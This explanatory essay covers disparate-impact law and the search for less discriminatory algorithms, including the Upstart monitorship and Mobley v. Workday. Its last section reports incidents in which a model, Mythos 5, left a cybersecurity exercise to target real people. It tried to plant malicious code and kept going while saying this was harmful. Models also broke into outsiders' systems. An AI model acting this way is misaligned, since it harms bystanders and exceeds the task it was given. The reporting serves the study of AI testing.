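Shortly after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* that employers defending a practice had to show that no acceptable alternative would serve its purpose equally well with a smaller racial impact. It added that the extra administrative cost of replacing an unlawful practice was not a defense. In 1975 the Supreme Court instead described a procedure in which the worker has to show the alternative, and most courts adopted this approach.

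In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Court made the worker's task harder by requiring the alternative to be equally effective and counting its cost and other burdens against it. Congress overrode this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Instead of writing its own standard, it restored the law on alternatives "as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before the ruling.

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that this law was unclear too. They conclude that, at a minimum, an alternative need not perform identically and can cost somewhat more. This is a reasonable reading of what Congress did, but it gives a judge no figure to apply. Some courts still ask for an "equally effective" alternative, and some have rejected alternatives because they cost too much, particularly when it was unclear that they would narrow the gap. One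 appeals court said in 1991 that an alternative must at least be economically feasible. It declined to decide whether a feasible but more expensive practice could count as equally effective, which anyone demanding a costly repair would need to know.

Agencies have sometimes asked more of firms in housing and lending. In 2013 the Department of Housing and Urban Development refused to require that alternatives be equally effective. The department has since proposed to eliminate that rule, according to *Comments To HUD on DI Proposal* (2026) by the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau investigated the lending arms of Honda and Toyota for letting car dealers mark up interest rates. In each case it named three alternative policies, all of which would have reduced the lender's revenue.

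### Two screeners with nearly the same accuracy

An employer that drops a written test has to find or design another one, but a developer building a model already produces many versions by trying different inputs and settings, and usually keeps the most accurate. Several versions may be about equally accurate but make mistakes about different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. Black and colleagues argue that a model with the same accuracy and a smaller gap between groups therefore almost always exists, and that developers rarely find one because they don't look for one.

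Suppose the invented employer tests two screeners on 1,000 women and 1,000 men whose later job performance it knows. Of these, 400 women and 500 men did well.

| | Screener A | Screener B |
|---|---|---|
| Women passed | 300 | 400 |
| Men passed | 500 | 500 |
| Selection ratio | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Correct decisions | 1,600 | 1,590 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 79.5% |

Screener B passes the same people as A, plus 100 more women. Of those women, 45 did well and 55 didn't, so B makes ten more mistakes than A in 2,000. If 50 had done well and 50 hadn't, the two would have been equally accurate.

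Whether half a point of accuracy is too much to give up depends on what the mistakes cost. If interviewing an unsuitable candidate wastes $200 and missing a good one costs $1,000, B leaves the employer $34,000 better off. A lender might lose $5,000 on a borrower who defaults and only $500 by turning away a good one. With the same numbers of mistakes, B would leave that lender $252,500 worse off. Accuracy gives both kinds of mistake the same weight, so a firm can make an alternative look worse by choosing a convenient measure. Black and colleagues would make firms justify the measure they use.

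The half-point difference may also be due to chance. With 2,000 people in the test, A's measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so A could easily score half a point lower on another group of applicants. The lender Upstart and its monitor disagreed for years about how to treat small differences like this.

### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart runs an online consumer lending platform whose model uses applicants' education as well as their finances. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that applicants from colleges serving mainly minority students paid more than similar applicants from elsewhere. Upstart disputed this. That December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the law firm Relman Colfax, working with statisticians, examine its model. No court ordered the review, and Upstart could reject the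 firm's recommendations.

The monitor found that Upstart approved Black applicants at less than 90 percent of the rate for white applicants, the monitor's threshold for seeking an alternative model. It searched for combinations of the model's existing inputs that would narrow the gap and adjusted the settings that control training. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) describes two of the resulting models.

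| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart keeps the details of its error measure secret, so outsiders can't judge how much a point matters. To calculate the measure, the company splits its loan data into parts, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for every part. The results vary from part to part, and the monitor calculated that the average across five parts had a standard error of 10 points. By using the model anyway, Upstart had in effect accepted that it might perform 10 points worse than its average, so the monitor reasoned that an alternative within those 10 points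 would serve Upstart's business as well. Model 2 was within that range, but Model 4 wasn't.

Upstart preferred to compare the two models directly on the same data. Suppose one model's errors on five batches of loans are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and another's are 485, 495, 505, 515 and 525. The second model's error is 5 points higher on every batch, so Upstart's method would count it as less accurate. But 5 points is less than the standard error of the first model's average, which is about 7, so the monitor would accept the second model.

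Upstart's method is better at showing which model is more accurate, but it doesn't show whether the difference matters to the business. The monitor's method is a rough way of judging that. Oddly, though, the loss it permits shrinks as the firm runs more tests. Upstart normally ran at least 15, which would have cut the permitted loss from 10 points to about 5 and left Model 2 only just within the limit.

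A more direct standard would use the drop in performance that a firm already tolerates. Relman Colfax reports that some lenders keep using a model until its performance drops by more than a set amount, such as 5 percent, and apply the same limit to less discriminatory alternatives. A lender that ignores a 3 percent drop in its ordinary checks can't plausibly reject a model that would help Black applicants because it performs 3 percent worse.

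The monitor also tested how long a difference in accuracy lasts by training a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on older loans. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This suggests that some measured differences largely disappear in use. However, the monitor had chosen the alternative's inputs using data that included the 2019 loans, which may have improved the alternative's result on them.

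Upstart would have gained from either alternative, because it earns a fee on each accepted loan. The expected losses would have fallen on the lenders and investors who supply the money. Meta could pass much of the burden of its fix on to advertisers, but Upstart feared that its funders would go elsewhere. The true loss may also have been smaller than estimated, because the profit estimates are based on the assumption that Upstart's existing model predicts perfectly, and it overestimated defaults.

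Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished, so it never adopted Model 2. The monitor recommended using the same method on later versions. Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, including a search for alternatives whenever a group's approval ratio fell below 0.90. It rejected the monitor's standard for how well an alternative must perform, and the monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement, according to the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024).

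Upstart said that its approach could reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. The monitor warned that a lender that insists on exactly equal performance will rarely if ever adopt an alternative, and that even elaborate testing then risks becoming "window-dressing". It also disagreed with the more hopeful view of multiplicity. In its experience, fairer models commonly perform somewhat worse, because the developer has already tuned the existing model for performance.

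The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart. The monitor's best precedent came from employment cases, where appeals courts have let cities treat close test scores as ties because such small differences mean little.

### Estimating a large model from small ones

The monitor could search for a better model because Upstart shared its data. A plaintiff may not get the model or the training data, because firms call both trade secrets. The plaintiff may also be unable to afford to train a model of the same size. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to use only small models to estimate what a large firm could have achieved.

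They measure performance by cross-entropy loss, which penalizes a model for giving a low probability to what actually happens. If y is 1 for an applicant who did well and 0 for one who didn't, and f is the model's predicted probability of doing well, the loss is the average of

−[y log f + (1 − y) log(1 − f)]

A lower loss means better predictions. The gap, Δ, is the difference between the two groups' average predictions. The Pareto frontier is a curve showing the lowest loss that models of a given size can reach at each gap. If the firm's model lies well away from the frontier, there should be a model with a smaller gap and no greater loss.

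The plaintiff trains a set of small models, each with a different penalty for the gap, and plots the loss and gap of each. The lower edge of these points is the frontier for small models. The plaintiff then fits seven constants, C₁ to C₇, to a formula, which simplifies to

loss = C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄ + C₅C₆[u/(2(1 − u)) − log(1 − u)] + C₅(1 − C₆)[(1 − u)/(2u) − log u]

where N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the number of training examples, and u = C₇ − Δ. N and D appear only in the early terms, which don't involve the gap. Larger models and more data therefore lower the whole curve without changing its shape. The plaintiff puts in the firm's N and D to get the frontier for a model as large as the firm's. Seven small models could be enough, though more would be better.

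Suppose the best small models have a loss of 0.50 at a gap of 0.10 and a loss of 0.52 at a gap of 0.05. If the formula predicts that models of the employer's size have losses 0.10 lower, they would have losses of 0.40 and 0.42 at the same gaps. An employer whose screener has a loss of 0.43 and a gap of 0.10 could then have halved the gap and also reduced its loss to 0.42. If the screener's loss is already 0.40, halving the gap would raise its loss by 0.02, and the question is again how much predictive performance the employer should give up.

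The formula can also help estimate cost. Given a target loss and gap, it estimates how large a model and how much data the firm would need. If a model much smaller than the firm's own would meet those targets, the firm can hardly call the alternative unaffordable. The estimate leaves out delay, lost revenue and the work of putting a new model into use, which may be most of the repair cost.

Cen and colleagues tested the formula on 10,000 invented people with 20 characteristics each. They trained neural networks of several sizes, with 100 different penalties and three runs for each. Although the data broke the formula's assumption that a person's group is unrelated to their other characteristics, the formula matched the measured frontiers well but not perfectly.

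This is far from evidence about a real hiring tool. The experiments used no real data and varied model size but not the amount of data. The constants also seem to have been fitted to all the model sizes together, which is easier than predicting a large model's results from those of small ones. Several sets of constants fitted about equally well, and the method gives no margin of error, so two experts could extend the same points to different frontiers.

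Cen and colleagues call the method conservative because the models a plaintiff trains can match the true frontier but not beat it. But they also suggest that a plaintiff might choose a curve entirely below the measured points, which could make the firm's options look better than they were.

The plaintiff still needs some test data, a small sample of the training data, and the firm's N and D. A court may also require an actual alternative, since the statute refers to one that the employer refuses to adopt. Cen and colleagues suggest that their estimate could then help persuade a judge to order the firm to hand over more, which seems its most realistic use for now.

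### Should firms have to search before anyone sues?

Black and colleagues would avoid much of this by making firms search for alternatives before they deploy a model. A firm that couldn't show a reasonable search would fail to prove that its model was necessary. The firm has the data and the staff, and it compares versions of its model anyway, so measuring each version's gap adds little work. They also argue that a firm can't sensibly call a model necessary if an equally accurate one with a smaller gap was easy to find. The 1978 Uniform Guidelines offer some precedent, because they told employers to look for alternatives when they validated a test.

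The obvious legal reply is that Title VII makes the worker demonstrate the alternative. Courts have sometimes considered alternatives when judging necessity, even since 1991, but a general duty to search for them would go beyond what most courts require. The housing department left the burden on plaintiffs in 2013 so that neither side would have to "prove a negative". That objection is weaker against Black and colleagues' proposal, because a firm would only have to show that it had looked for an alternative, not that none existed.

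A stronger reply is that searching creates evidence against the firm. Every search leaves a record of rejected models, and Black and colleagues say that a plaintiff could use one of them to show that the firm knew of a better option. But an honest search can reject the model that later proves fairest, as Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, found. (Solon Barocas worked on both papers.)

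They trained 10,000 versions of each of several models on two public datasets. They then repeatedly drew 100 versions, picked the one with the smallest gap on one set of people, and checked it on another. On an income dataset, this reduced the gap by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the model and the search method. The predictions of the most accurate type of model also improved. But in the same tests, the chosen version had the smallest gap of the 100 on the second set of people only 30 to 37 percent of the time. On a smaller credit dataset, the search produced no significant improvement and picked the best version about as often as a random draw would.

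If a court treated every rejected model that later looked better as proof of guilt, lawyers would have good reason to advise firms against looking for better models. The law could avoid this by judging a firm on what its data showed when it chose its model. Employers might still worry about suits from people who lose out when a selection method is changed to reduce disparities. In 2009, the Supreme Court ruled for New Haven firefighters who sued after the city discarded the results of a promotion exam because of racial disparities in the scores.

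A duty to search seems worthwhile with that protection, but on its own it would probably change few decisions. Upstart did search for alternatives, and the dispute was over which ones it had to accept. A firm that is allowed to reject any less accurate alternative can document a thorough search every year and keep its old model.

### When an alternative exists only on paper

A plaintiff can make the opposite mistake and demand a model that wouldn't work. Laufer and colleagues show that someone who has already seen the data can almost always find a model that beats the firm's on that data. For example, a rule could select everyone in the old data who did well and everyone in the new data. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and show no gap between groups on the new, but it would be useless for choosing the next applicant. A complex model can fit past data almost as closely without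 anyone noticing. Laufer and colleagues would therefore have courts ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to perform as well on people outside the data, which no formula can settle.

They are just as skeptical of two excuses firms might make. One is that accuracy and equal selection rates always conflict. In the earlier example, 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women were suitable, so a perfect screener would pass more men. Laufer and colleagues measure a model's usefulness as the share of suitable people it passes minus the share of unsuitable people it passes. (The formula can also weight the two shares differently.) In the example, the conflict begins only when this measure exceeds about 0.91. Screener A scores 0.59, so some other way of choosing among the same people would be just as useful and have no gap in selection rates. It may not be possible to build a model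 that chooses that way, but the employer can't claim that such a selection is mathematically impossible.

The other excuse is that the search would take too much computation. Finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. But Laufer and colleagues prove that a firm with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a model very close to the best one. A real firm has only a sample, so the proof doesn't guarantee a quick search. Still, it means that a law requiring a clear improvement, rather than the best possible model, would be much easier to obey.

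The right data also depends on what the court is deciding. Suppose the employer had two screeners that looked identical in testing and picked one at random, and a year of real applicants shows that the other has a much smaller gap. It seems unfair to punish the employer for something it couldn't have known. But if the court is deciding which screener the employer should use from now on, ignoring the year of evidence would be foolish. Laufer and colleagues leave this conflict for courts to resolve. A court could order the switch without awarding damages for the first year, and hold the employer liable if it kept the worse screener after seeing the results.

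## Who can bring a case over an AI system in 2026, and against whom?

A court can order an employer to switch to a fairer model, but an employer that rents its software may have no other model to switch to. The firm that built an AI system (the developer) is often not the firm that uses it on people (the deployer). Title VII was written for employers, and until recently it was unclear whether a rejected applicant could sue a software company. The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in a California federal court in February 2023.

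### Can a software company be an employer's agent?

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruiting software and been rejected every time. He applied to one company, Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour. His résumé lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, so software could have inferred his race and rough age.

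Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers that rejected him. A single rejection would have proved very little, and Workday was what the employers had in common. A judge dismissed his first complaint in January 2024, partly because it did not make clear "what or whose specific use of the tools" he was challenging, according to JD Supra's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss*. When Mobley tried again, the EEOC filed a brief on his side, arguing that an AI vendor could be directly liable for discrimination its software causes, according to the law firm Seyfarth's annual review, *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

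Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted one version of that theory in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Title VII and the age and disability statutes define an employer to include "any agent of" an employer. Lin reasoned that a company becomes an agent when employers hand it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, and that it makes no difference whether a person or a program rejects them. She rejected Mobley's other argument, that Workday is an employment agency, because he had not shown that it finds candidates for employers. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination.

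Workday replied that the word "agent" only makes employers liable for what their agents do. At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that rejects every graduate of a historically Black college, without telling the employers that buy it. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that employers would be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew about this, which means that on Workday's reading neither they nor the vendor would be liable for it.

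Under this theory, a vendor is not an agent if its software merely applies criteria the employer chose, just as the maker of a spreadsheet is not. The outcome therefore depends on how much Workday's software decides. Lin has not ruled on that, because at this stage she had to assume that Mobley's account was true.

### The age collective

Mobley then asked to bring the age claim on behalf of other applicants. Federal age cases use collective actions, which people have to join, unlike class actions, which include everyone who fits the description unless they opt out. Lin approved a collective in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). It was open to people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and whom its AI had not recommended. The standard at this stage is low, and approval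 meant only that these people would receive notice of the suit.

Workday argued that the applicants had too little in common to sue together. It said that employers choose whether to switch on its AI features, and that the effects could vary with each employer's workforce. It also said that Mobley and the four people who had joined him had not met the minimum requirements for every job, and that some of their applications had led to interviews. Lin answered that the applicants all raised the same question, whether the system puts older applicants at a disadvantage, and that the answer would be the same for all of them. She cited the Supreme Court's Wal-Mart decision, which did not let the women sue as a class but left open the possibility of a class action when a company gives every applicant the same biased test.

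She also ruled that applicants can seek an order to stop the practice without showing that they would have got the job. They need only show that they competed on unequal terms and plan to apply through Workday again. An order to change the software is therefore easier to seek than damages, which may depend on each applicant's qualifications.

Workday warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, and that the collective could include hundreds of millions of people. Just over 15,000 people have joined. Even if only 10 million were eligible, that would be about 0.15 percent of them.

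### Two rulings that widened the case

In March 2026, Judge Lin held that the federal age discrimination statute lets job applicants, not just employees, sue over disparate impact. The Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held the opposite (HR Dive, 2026). Workday asked to appeal the question to the Ninth Circuit immediately, but Lin refused in July because that would not end the case any sooner. If the Ninth Circuit eventually agrees with the other two circuits, the 15,000 people in the collective will lose their claim.

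The June 2026 ruling concerned California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday argued that the act could not protect applicants who live in other states, and that its own liability as an agent depended on its customers' liability. Lin rejected both arguments, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood of Duane Morris, a law firm that defends employers. The act can protect out-of-state applicants because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. A 2023 California Supreme Court decision makes agents liable for their own actions.

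The ruling could affect developers other than Workday. An applicant in Ohio may be able to use California law against a California developer without proving that any particular employer broke the law. The state act also lacks Title VII's caps on damages. But the ruling only lets these claims go forward, and Workday says its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes".

### Who has the evidence?

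To show disparate impact, the plaintiffs need to compare how the software treats different groups. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. According to CDF Labor Law (2026), she found that Workday did not control the data because under its contracts each customer owns the data. A year earlier, Lin had noted that the contracts let Workday look at applicants' data under a court order, but she was deciding how to notify people, not what evidence Workday had to hand over. The plaintiffs can still demand data from the employers, but hundreds are involved.

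Beeler also ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data secret. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers curated it and used the results. If a firm can keep its results from plaintiffs, finding a fault no longer makes it much more likely to lose in court, so it has less reason to avoid testing but also less reason to repair an expensive fault. Workday tells reporters that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups, but outsiders can't check the results.

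On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify class actions as well. They argue that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, so it learns to favor applicants who resemble current employees, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. Workday disputes this.

Workday responded on November 10 with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026) summarizes. One opposes the classes, and the other asks Lin to break up the age collective. Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the decisions at issue. It points out that the case concerns three features, built by two companies and trained on different data. It also argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. The data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include age,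 so their expert did not analyze it. The expert also declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections.

A lack of age data is a serious weakness in an age discrimination case, but it isn't evidence that the software is fair. The plaintiffs may be able to estimate ages from graduation dates, as Lin suggested in 2025.

Workday also notes that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence about the software's effect. People join a suit like this because employers rejected them, so their accounts would look much the same whatever the software did.

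Mobley's own record is weak evidence for a similar reason. In 2024 employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, bad luck alone would leave about 40 of every 100,000 people who sent 100 applications without an offer. Applicants differ in how well they suit the jobs, so the real number is probably much higher. A hundred rejections are a good reason to investigate but can't show what the software did.

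In January 2026 Lin questioned whether the plaintiffs' lawyers could handle a class action and said the evidence indicated that they had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She will hear both of Workday's arguments on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members can still sue individually, though few will pay a lawyer to find out why a computer gave them a low score.

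### One firm can repair, another decides

Workday's defense describes a real problem. The employers that reject applicants can't inspect or change the model, while the developer, which can fix it once for every customer, says it rejects nobody.

Suppose 1,000 employers use the same faulty screener, which they can't repair but its developer could for $8 million. Each employer expects to pay $20,000 in penalties over the fault but would lose $50,000 by giving up the screener, so each saves money by keeping it. Together they expect to pay $20 million, more than twice the cost of the repair. If the law holds only employers liable, the developer faces no penalty for leaving the fault in place.

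Employers could solve this with contracts that make the developer cover their penalties. The developer would then expect to pay the whole $20 million and would make the repair. Humma, an employment lawyer, warns companies that they may be liable for tools they bought and advises them to check where their contracts put the liability. A large employer may be able to negotiate such a term, but a small one probably has to accept whatever the developer offers and has little idea of the risk.

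Holding only the developer liable would not address the gaps in hiring between groups that employers can cause by how they use a sound model. For example, an employer that interviews only applicants with scores in the top 2 percent may shut out a group that would do well with a lower cutoff.

In some cases no single firm's product is at fault. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) review research on hiring software and the rules that govern it. They describe systems that employers assemble from several vendors' parts, such as a program that reads résumés and another that ranks them. Each part may look unbiased when its maker tests it, but the combined system may still discriminate.

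For example, one vendor's program might read only the last ten years of a résumé, and another vendor's model might then give points for each skill the job requires. An older applicant who learned one of those skills fifteen years ago gets no credit for it, even though each vendor applies the same rule to everyone. The employer sees only that fewer older people reach the interview. The employer or either vendor could fix this, but each can plausibly blame the other two.

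Vendors also update their models and employers adjust their cutoffs, so an annual audit may describe a system that nobody uses any more. Under New York City's audit law, a vendor can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets.

Sharma and Molamohammadi go further and argue that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperated. That seems too pessimistic. If the firms cooperated, an auditor could run the same applicants through the whole chain, record who got through, then swap one part at a time to see which one changed the result. This would be slow and expensive, but the main obstacle is that the firms don't have to cooperate. Sharma and Molamohammadi also didn't measure any hiring system, so their study can't show how often combinations of this kind cause harm.

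### The federal retreat

A plaintiff with a case like Mobley's can no longer expect help from the EEOC. In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The EEOC withdrew its guidance on AI that year, and in September it moved to close charges that rested on disparate impact alone. Outside employment, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to stop applying disparate impact under the main fair lending statute, and the housing department has proposed to eliminate its own disparate-impact rule. With contractor reviews for race and sex also gone, federal officials are unlikely to look for a screener that unintentionally rejects too many women.

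The administration's main reason, given in the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion, is that fear of liability leads employers to balance their workforces by race instead of judging people on merit. This worry has some force for software, because it is much easier for a developer to adjust a model until its ratios pass than for a personnel office to change whom it hires. But Title VII's ban on adjusting test scores and its business necessity defense limit that risk. When a screener marks people down for something irrelevant, such as attending a women's college, fixing that fault makes selection based more on merit.

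Critics also point out that the president can change little alone. As Humma notes, neither an executive order nor the withdrawal of guidance overturns decades of court decisions. The EEOC can still pursue intentional discrimination, like the fixed age limits it alleged at iTutorGroup. A worker whose charge the agency drops can still sue, but she loses an investigator who could demand the employer's records at public expense. The *Mobley* plaintiffs' trouble getting data suggests that this is a serious loss.

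### State laws and the European Union

State officials can still act without waiting for a complaint. The Massachusetts attorney general obtained the settlement in which the student lender Earnest changed its underwriting, and several states have passed laws on AI in hiring.

Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one, and has required them to disclose that they use it. Connecticut passed a broader act in May. Since October 1, an employer there can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by arguing that software made the decision (Mills 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). The state's human rights commission may take an employer's bias testing into account, but testing doesn't guarantee protection. Employers will have to disclose more about their tools from October 2027.

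Under the Connecticut rule, an employer can't blame the software, but the rule doesn't give it any power to repair a developer's model. The rule may still lead the employer to press its vendor harder or stop using the tool.

California has done more to make developers liable. Regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated hiring tools, and they treat a company that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent. This rule is close to the theory Lin accepted under federal law, but it doesn't depend on how federal appeals courts read Title VII.

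Colorado's 2024 act, the most ambitious plan, would have required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering it. The legislature delayed the start from February to the end of June 2026, then replaced the act in May before it took effect. Companies have time to lobby against laws that impose duties in advance. It is harder for them to prevent a suit like Mobley's by lobbying, because it relies on statutes from the 1960s.

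The European Union's AI Act also divides duties between developers and deployers. It classes recruitment software as high-risk, so developers must use representative data, manage risks and assess their systems before selling them, while employers must provide human oversight and monitor the results. A developer that finds its system doesn't comply must correct it, disable it, or take it off the market. This requirement is closer to a duty to repair than anything in the American state laws described here. The duties for hiring systems were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

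Some American job applicants are trying a route that doesn't require proof of discrimination. In January 2026, plaintiffs in California sued Eightfold AI, another hiring software company, for allegedly compiling reports on applicants without their knowledge and ranking them by "likelihood of success". The suit relies on consumer-reporting law, which Congress wrote with credit bureaus in mind. That law gives people the right to see and dispute their reports. If the plaintiffs win, applicants may learn what the software recorded about them, but Eightfold could comply by disclosing the reports without changing how it ranks people.

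## How far does the record carry over to other AI faults?

An AI system can also deceive its users, give dangerous advice or break the rules of a task. A firm that knows about such a fault faces the same choice as the employer with the biased screener, and the same repair condition applies. But nearly all the evidence on what makes firms change concerns discrimination. Some AI faults are easier to correct than a manager's bias, and others are much harder.

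### Changing one detail and running it again

A manager who turned down a woman may not know whether he would have hired a man with the same record. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that software makes this question easier to answer, because anyone with access to a screening program can change one detail of an application and run it again. The paper concedes that nobody can tell what a complex model will do by reading its code. But an expert can run the model on as many applicants as a court wants, and can look up what the developer built it to predict, what information it was given and which past cases it was trained on.

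Tests of an AI résumé screener can be much more precise than tests of an employer. Testers need thousands of applications to detect a typical racial gap at one big employer, because replies vary for many reasons besides race. A screener that always gives the same résumé the same score has no such variation, so a single pair of résumés that differ only in the name can show that the name lowered the score. A few thousand pairs would show how often this happens.

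Kleinberg and colleagues' argument depends on rules requiring firms to store every component of an algorithm, including its training data, and open them to examination. Without such rules, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect. The *Mobley* plaintiffs' trouble getting data from Workday is not encouraging. Kleinberg and colleagues' argument also covers only software that picks people by predicting an outcome, and they note that other kinds of algorithm need their own analysis.

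Still, a recent investigation used much the same method on a very different fault. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running cybersecurity exercises with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. The model did no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

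In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used AISI's record of the run to restart the model in a simulation from a point just before it acted, change the information it had, and see what it did next. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 carried on in every run. Yet when they stopped and asked it, its answer was usually that carrying on would harm a real person and was outside the task. Most of the other models they tested showed a similar but smaller mismatch between their actions and their answers.

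Nobody could rerun a personnel manager's decision like this. The result is also a reason to be wary of testing a model by asking it questions, which is a little like judging an employer by its written policy.

### One repair for everybody

The largest sued firms in Knight and colleagues' study seem to have changed how they promoted people at headquarters while leaving their branches much as they were. A developer that retrains a model on its own servers, by contrast, can change it for every user in a day. The repair therefore costs little per person protected, and an inspector has to check one system instead of hundreds of branches.

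But the repair also changes the system for people who had no problem with it. If a chatbot stops answering questions about drug doses, it becomes safer for a few users but less useful to nurses. That lost usefulness may outweigh the money spent on the repair. Developers also can't repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

Some faults may also come from the training that makes a product valuable. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5 broke the rules because its training favored completing tasks, although they had little information about that training. If they are right, removing the fault could make the model worse at finishing difficult work, so a firm would have more reason to resist than the face-analysis vendors did.

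### Rare faults with nothing to compare

A tester can measure discrimination without knowing who deserved the job, because two equally qualified applicants should get the same answer. But if a chatbot recommends the same wrong drug dose to everyone, comparing groups won't reveal the error. Someone has to decide what the right dose was, and experts may disagree.

Testers can sometimes create a comparison by changing one detail of a request. To find out whether a chatbot flatters people, they could ask it to grade the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. If the grades differ, the chatbot is responding to something other than the essay. But the comparison doesn't show which grade was right, and for many kinds of bad advice there is no obvious detail to change.

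Rarity is a bigger obstacle. If a fault appears in a share q of conversations, the chance that n test conversations all look fine is

(1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations. A tester who holds 1,000 conversations has a 90 percent chance of missing the fault. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it, the tester needs about 30,000 conversations, or three divided by the fault rate. If the public holds ten million conversations a day with the same chatbot, about 1,000 will contain the fault.

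Records can help here as well. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which its models might have had internet access, and found three incidents (one per 47,000 records) in which a model had broken into outsiders' systems. It later found a fourth in records it had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude reviewed the records that a first scan had flagged, so the search may have missed things that Claude tends to overlook. But an outsider with a few hundred test runs would very probably have found nothing.

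A fault that is rare overall can be common in particular conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in AISI's exercises. A tester who knows which conditions bring out a fault may need only a few dozen runs to find it, so publishing the details of an incident can save later testers a lot of work.

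### Victims outside any protected class

Title VII doesn't help a person who followed dangerous advice, unless the fault involved race, sex or another protected trait. The victim has to rely on other law, such as product liability, negligence or consumer protection. That can be an advantage, because Title VII's $300,000 cap doesn't apply to those claims. A jury can also understand a death or an injury more easily than a low score from a hiring screener. Bad publicity is a stronger threat too, because some chatbot harms are far more immediate and concentrated than those of biased hiring.

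On the other hand, nobody collects yearly counts of bad AI advice the way the EEOC collects them on employers' workforces. Some victims also aren't users. The developer whose project Mythos 5 targeted, for example, had no dealings with Anthropic and no obvious way of knowing that a model had created the fake accounts.

Pressure over a single death helped to change Character.AI, a widely used chatbot service that lets people talk with invented characters, some of which present themselves as therapists or doctors. A wrongful-death suit in 2024 alleged that its chatbots had drawn a child into an exploitative relationship and contributed to his suicide. Several states then began investigating, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In October 2025 the company announced that by November 25 it would bar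 users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

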